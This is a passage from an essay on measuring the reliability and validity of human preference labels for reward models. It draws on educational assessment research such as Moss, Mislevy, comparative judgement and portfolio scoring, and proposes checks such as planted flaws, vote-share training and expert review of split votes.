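Pamela Moss, an educational measurement theorist, titled a 1994 article "Can There Be Validity Without Reliability?" She was writing about assessments such as portfolios, which are collections of a person's work. The tasks can vary between portfolios, and readers judge several pieces together, so their scores may agree too little to justify a decision about anyone. Examiners can raise agreement by standardising the tasks and the scoring, but O'Neill recounts that Moss thought standardised assessments couldn't document some intellectual activities.

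Her alternative came from hermeneutics, the study of interpretation. The readers who know the context best would read the whole collection, interpret each piece in light of the others, and argue from the evidence until they reached a consensus or a compromise. According to *Theory Under Construction*, a book chapter about writing assessment, she pointed out that educators already make hiring and tenure decisions this way. She objected that conventional scoring tries to exclude readers' values and their knowledge of the context, and prevents them from discussing the work.

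Suppose one of the five syrup raters had redone the sum. She would lose 4–1 if they voted separately, but if they talked first, she could show the others her working and the warm answer would lose 5–0. A confident rater with a bad argument might also talk four others out of a correct verdict, and that panel would be unanimous too.

### Two meanings of reliability

The psychometrician Mislevy (1994), in *Can There Be Reliability Without "Reliability"?*, argued that whether there can be validity without reliability depends on what reliability means. There can be if it means only KR-20 coefficients or correlations between raters, because those figures don't suit every problem. But validity does require reliability in the sense of credible evidence for the conclusion someone wants to draw. A person who uncritically accepts misleading or fraudulent evidence might still reach the right conclusion,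 but only by coincidence.

*Psychometric Principles in Student Assessment* (Mislevy, Wilson and colleagues, 2002) develops this idea by treating reliability and validity as properties of an argument rather than a formula. An examiner has to ask what the data are evidence about, and whether something else could explain them. By this standard, a sixth vote for the warm answer from a similar rater wouldn't strengthen the argument, because it couldn't rule out that the raters simply liked how the answer reads.

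Moss and Mislevy disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Moss accepted that reliability standards exist partly so that people are treated fairly, and said she wanted to add to conventional methods, not overturn them. Mislevy accepted that the familiar statistics are sometimes the wrong tool and that measurement specialists could learn from hermeneutics, though he wanted people to understand the principles behind psychometric methods first. In *The Resolution of Some Paradoxes Related to Reliability and Validity*, Li (2003) blames inconsistent definitions of reliability for some unnecessary controversies in the field.

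To estimate the error in readers' scores, an analyst needs the readers to work separately, but Moss wanted them to challenge each other. A developer can meet both needs by recording every rater's vote before any discussion, then recording the panel's decision separately.

Moss's proposal only partly applies to preference labels. Her readers might spend hours on one person's work and know a good deal about that person, whereas preference raters usually have a few minutes and don't know who asked the question. If three people discussed each of 10,000 pairs for five minutes, it would take 2,500 hours of work, so a developer could do this for only a selection of pairs. The reward model also needs a label or a number, and converting a careful interpretation into one can lose most of its value. Ginette Delandshere and Anthony Petrosky, who developed a certification procedure for American teachers,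 had judges write interpretive summaries and then translated these into scores. *Theory Under Construction* quotes them calling the process "contrived, somewhat arbitrary, and overly reductionist".

Her point about context carries over, because a rater who knows Malaysian history or paediatric dosing may have a good reason to disagree with everyone else. Schutz and Moss (2004) later observed, in *Reasonable Decisions in Portfolio Assessment*, that some portfolios are more ambiguous than others and so more likely to produce divergent readings, which also applies here. A developer should examine the items that raters disagreed on before retraining the raters.

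### Comparing without a rubric

Some examiners now let judges apply their own standards and combine many judgements statistically instead of relying on discussion. In comparative judgement, a judge sees two pieces of work and picks the better one, usually without a rubric. Each piece is compared many times, against different pieces and by different judges, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the results into a scale. Harsh judges can't lower everyone's scores, because they have to pick a winner each time.

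Preference raters also choose between two answers, but developers often train them towards one standard and collect only a few votes per pair. Comparative judgement relies on judges noticing different things. In *Comparative Judgment*, a study of second-language writing, raters gave widely varying reasons for their choices and the ranking was only moderately reliable, but the pooled judgements aligned closely with an established rubric. This resembles the earlier example of the depth rater and the polish rater, whose averaged scores were better than either rater's own.

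The main drawback of comparative assessment is the number of comparisons it needs. *Comparative approaches to the assessment of writing* (Bouwer, Lesterhuis and colleagues, 2024) cites an analysis of 49 such assessments, in which each text needed about 12 comparisons for a reliability of 0.70 and 17 for 0.80. Since every comparison covers two texts, 1,000 texts would need about 8,500 comparisons to reach 0.80. In the paper's own study, students took about four hours to make 225 comparisons of children's descriptions of a school, or 64 seconds each. At that pace, 8,500 comparisons would take about 150 hours.

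That is manageable for schools, and the company No More Marking reports in *Comparative Judgement compared with traditional writing assessments* that it used the method on nearly two million pieces of writing in six years. The method fits AI feedback less well, because asking whether a good recipe is better than good tax advice makes little sense. A developer would have to compare many answers to the same prompt. Ten answers with 17 comparisons each would require 85 comparisons per prompt, since each comparison covers two answers. The method therefore suits a small test set better than a large training set.

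Removing the rubric also leaves raters' shared tastes in place. For example, the lawyers in JudgmentBench who chose without rubrics may have relied heavily on length. *Exploring the Validity of Comparative Judgement* (2022), an experiment by an English exam organisation, measured the effects of several such tastes. Ten experienced examiners ranked physical education exam scripts from students aged about 16. The examiners didn't know that the researchers had made two versions of each of 40 scripts, differing in one feature that shouldn't affect the result. Each examiner saw only one version of a script.

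| Change to the script | Scripts | Average effect, in marks out of 60 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace wrong answers with blanks | 10 | −5.20 | 0.026 |
| Make the handwriting easier to read | 10 | +4.65 | 0.054 |
| Correct spelling, punctuation and grammar | 10 | +1.25 | 0.444 |
| Remove crossings-out and stray text | 10 | +0.95 | 0.776 |

(The p-value is the probability of an effect at least this large if the change really made no difference.)

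Wrong answers and blanks both earn zero marks, but judges apparently penalised blanks. The effect was 1.04 points on the Bradley–Terry scale, which means a script with wrong answers would beat the same script with blanks about 74% of the time. The exercise's reliability of 0.80 would not have revealed this penalty, and judges tended to agree with one another on the scripts where blanks were penalised most.

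The p-value of 0.026 is only suggestive, because the experiment tested four changes with just ten scripts per change. An earlier experiment found a penalty of about two marks for blanks, which could also have been chance. The method is more useful than the particular numbers, because researchers can use it without knowing a script's true quality, as long as they know what they changed.

### Testing whether calibration narrowed judgement

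A developer could use the same method to find out whether a calibration session makes raters notice fewer flaws. First, people who didn't write the rubric would list flaws that matter to users. The rubric will cover some of these, such as a missing dose, but not others, such as a dose that ignores an allergy the user mentioned. The developer then makes a clean and a flawed version of each answer. Raters score one version of each, attend the calibration session, and score the same versions again a few weeks later, without learning in between which ones contain flaws.

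A rater who becomes harsher will mark down more flawed answers without having noticed anything new, so the test also has to count false alarms:

detection = share of flawed answers marked down − share of clean answers marked down

A group of experts scores the items twice, at the same interval as the raters but without the calibration session. Their scores show whether a careful reader can find the flaws and how much a second look alone helps. Subtracting their improvement from the raters' improvement gives an estimate of the session's effect. But experts may gain less from practice than ordinary raters, so a developer with the budget should also have a random half of the raters skip the session.

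Here are three possible outcomes, with invented numbers:

| Group | Flaws in the rubric: before → after | Flaws outside it: before → after | Estimated effect of calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters, if both rates rise | 60% → 80% | 40% → 55% | +15 and +10 points |
| Raters, if only the first rises | 60% → 80% | 40% → 45% | +15 and 0 points |
| Raters, if the second falls | 60% → 80% | 40% → 25% | +15 and −20 points |
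| Uncalibrated experts | 75% → 80% | 70% → 75% | – |

If both rates rise, the session probably taught raters to read more carefully, and the developer should keep it. If only the first rises, the session helped raters catch the flaws the rubric covers and did no measurable harm. But raters still miss more than half of the other flaws, so the developer should add the serious ones to the rubric or find another way to catch them.

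If raters catch a smaller share of the flaws outside the rubric after a calibration session, the session has narrowed their judgement. Whether that reduces validity depends on the flaws. It doesn't matter if raters stop penalising an unusual font, but it is dangerous if they stop penalising answers that ignore a user's allergy. The total number of flaws caught can rise even as raters miss more of those outside the rubric. Suppose that 1,000 answers contain 100 flaws covered by the rubric and 50 that aren't. Before the session, a rater catches 60 of the covered flaws and 20 of the others, for a total of 80. Afterwards, the same rater catches 80 of the covered flaws and about 12 of the others, for a total of about 92.

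Agreement would be a misleading measure of how well raters catch flaws outside the rubric. Suppose raters judge independently and never mark down a clean answer. When 40% of them catch a flaw, two raters give the same verdict on the flawed answer 52% of the time. If detection falls to 25%, they agree 62.5% of the time, because they more often miss the flaw together. If detection rises to 55%, agreement drops slightly, to 50.5%. A developer who judged the session by agreement on these answers would prefer the outcome in which raters caught fewer flaws.

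The test would take 240 hours of rater time if 30 raters each scored 80 answers twice, at three minutes per answer. If 20 of those answers had flaws outside the rubric, the raters would give 600 verdicts on them in each round. The margin of error on the change would be at least 5 percentage points, and wider in practice because the same raters and flaws recur. The test could therefore detect a fall of 20 points but not one of 3.

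Planted flaws can also reveal only the blind spots that someone thought to test for. Asking users and specialists to suggest flaws would help, as would drawing on complaints about earlier models.

### Cheaper checks

For some answers, a developer can compare the labels with facts established later, such as whether a program passed a full set of tests or whether a pharmacist confirmed a dose. If 20 of 200 randomly chosen labels were wrong, the estimated error rate would be roughly 6% to 14%. This comparison gives the most direct evidence of validity, but it is slow and works mainly for questions with checkable answers. Used alone, it may reveal nothing about how well the labels capture qualities such as tact.

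Agreement figures are more useful when broken down by difficulty. Suppose raters agree on 95% of easy items and 55% of hard ones, and 80% of the items are easy. The overall figure is 87%, which hides the fact that raters are close to guessing on the hard items. The developer should decide which items are hard before looking at the votes, perhaps by how many steps it takes to check an answer. Defining hard items as those with split votes would make low agreement on them inevitable, and would class the syrup question as easy.

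In *Assessing Writing Constructs*, Ross and LeGrand (2017) calculated reader agreement for each trait scored in 1,315 student portfolios at the University of Pennsylvania. The student's own teacher and an outside reader scored each portfolio, with readers drawn from a teaching staff who represented 24 disciplines. Their scores were identical less than the recommended 70% of the time, but identical or adjacent more than 90% of the time. Ross and LeGrand question whether exact agreement is even a relevant goal when the purpose is to help students learn. They still found the trait-level figures useful, because low agreement could point to a problem with the curriculum, the training of readers or the definition of the trait.

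Low agreement can also come from carelessness, which a developer shouldn't mistake for a range of views. Repeating items helps identify raters who can't reproduce their own choices. Developers can also include a few answers with glaring faults, such as a reply about the wrong city. It is reasonable to drop a rater who keeps missing these faults, whether or not they side with the majority on difficult questions.

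A free-text field lets raters report what influenced their choice that the rubric doesn't mention. One rater's note about an ignored allergy may be more useful than another thousand votes. But the field takes time to fill in and to read, and people are bad at identifying their own reasons. In the physical education experiment, researchers watched the ten examiners at work. Seven mentioned missing answers, which apparently did affect their rankings, but five also mentioned crossings-out and other untidiness, which had almost no measurable effect. Comments are therefore a good source of ideas for planted flaws, but they can't replace testing raters with those flaws.

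### Keeping the votes

All of these checks are easier if the developer keeps and releases each rater's label, with an anonymous code for the rater, instead of only the final verdict. Outsiders can then ask questions the developer didn't think of. Jha could compare crowdworkers with experts in MultiPref only because the dataset lists their votes separately. Releasing individual labels puts raters' privacy at risk, since a long record of someone's views on politics or religion might identify them even without a name. Raters should therefore know about the release before they agree to the work.

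A developer can also train a reward model on the distribution of votes. If a share q of raters chose answer A, and the model gives A a probability p of winning, training minimises:

loss = −q ln(p) − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

The loss is lowest when p equals q, so a 4–1 vote trains the model to move p towards 0.8. Using the majority label instead sets q to 1, the same value a unanimous vote would give.

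With few raters, the raw shares can still be too extreme. If 70% of all possible raters would choose A, five raters drawn at random will choose it unanimously about 17% of the time. One simple correction is to add an imaginary vote to each side, which turns 5–0 into 6–1. The table shows the score gap between the two answers that would fit a single pair best:

| Vote | Majority label | Raw vote shares | Shares with one vote added to each side |
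|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | No limit | No limit | 1.79 |
| 4–1 | No limit | 1.39 | 0.92 |
| 3–2 | No limit | 0.41 | 0.29 |

The correction would limit the damage from the unanimous mistake about the syrup, but the warm answer would still win. It would also weaken the signal from pairs where the raters are unanimous and correct.

Vote shares don't show why raters disagreed. Three tired raters and two alert ones can produce the same 3–2 split as two groups with different values, and the model is then trained on the same target. This may be one reason training on every vote mostly made Zhang and colleagues' reward model less decisive. A version that also predicted a spread was only somewhat better at recognising strongly split pairs.

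Developers can reasonably object that a chatbot has to give some answer even when raters disagree. Sometimes the disagreement suggests a better answer. If raters are split on whether Malaysia became independent in 1957 or 1963, someone can write a third answer that explains both dates. In other cases, such as whether to refuse a request, the developer has to choose. It can treat the choice as a policy decision, record who made it and why, and keep the original votes. Then the reward model gets a clear label, and nobody later mistakes the decision for a consensus among raters.

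### Sending splits to experts

Experts can settle some disputes that a filter would delete. O'Neill describes a two-stage system at Washington State University for placing new students in writing courses. Readers first decided only whether a student belonged in the standard course, which most students took. Students who didn't clearly fit went to a panel of expert readers, who could discuss difficult cases. Smith's system at Pittsburgh also relied on teachers' knowledge of particular courses. A developer could copy the Washington system by sending specialists only the items on which raters split.

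The earlier example of 1,000 preference pairs gives an idea of the benefit. Three raters were unanimous on 604 pairs and split on 396. Suppose experts judge the split pairs and are right 90% of the time on every type:

| Method | Pairs kept | Wrong labels | Deceptive pairs labelled correctly | Deceptive pairs labelled wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1,000 | 168 | 22 | 78 |
| Keep only unanimous pairs | 604 | 48 | 3 | 34 |
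| Send splits to experts | 1,000 | 87 | 59 | 41 |

Sending split pairs to experts gives an error rate of about 9%, close to the filter's 8%, without discarding any pairs. It also gives far more deceptive pairs the right label. At five minutes each, the 396 pairs would take an expert 33 hours.

The benefit depends on how good the experts are. The majority was already right on about 69% of the split pairs, so experts who did worse than that would add errors. Their qualifications don't guarantee they will do better, and the screened experts in MultiPref disagreed on half of all pairs. Before paying for thousands of expert judgments, a developer should test the experts on questions with known answers and on planted flaws, as it would ordinary raters.

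This system also misses the pairs on which the raters were unanimously wrong. To find those, the developer also has to send experts a random sample of unanimous pairs. A sample of 60 would contain about five wrong labels on average. The experts should judge these pairs without seeing the earlier votes, since knowing that three people had agreed might discourage them from checking.

Experts share blind spots too, especially if they trained in the same place or follow the same guidelines. Three doctors might all overlook a legal problem in an answer about medical consent, and a lawyer might overlook a dangerous drug interaction. Choosing experts from different fields should make their errors less alike, though they may then disagree more often. One person with a calculator can check the dose in the syrup question, so the developer doesn't need a larger panel for it.
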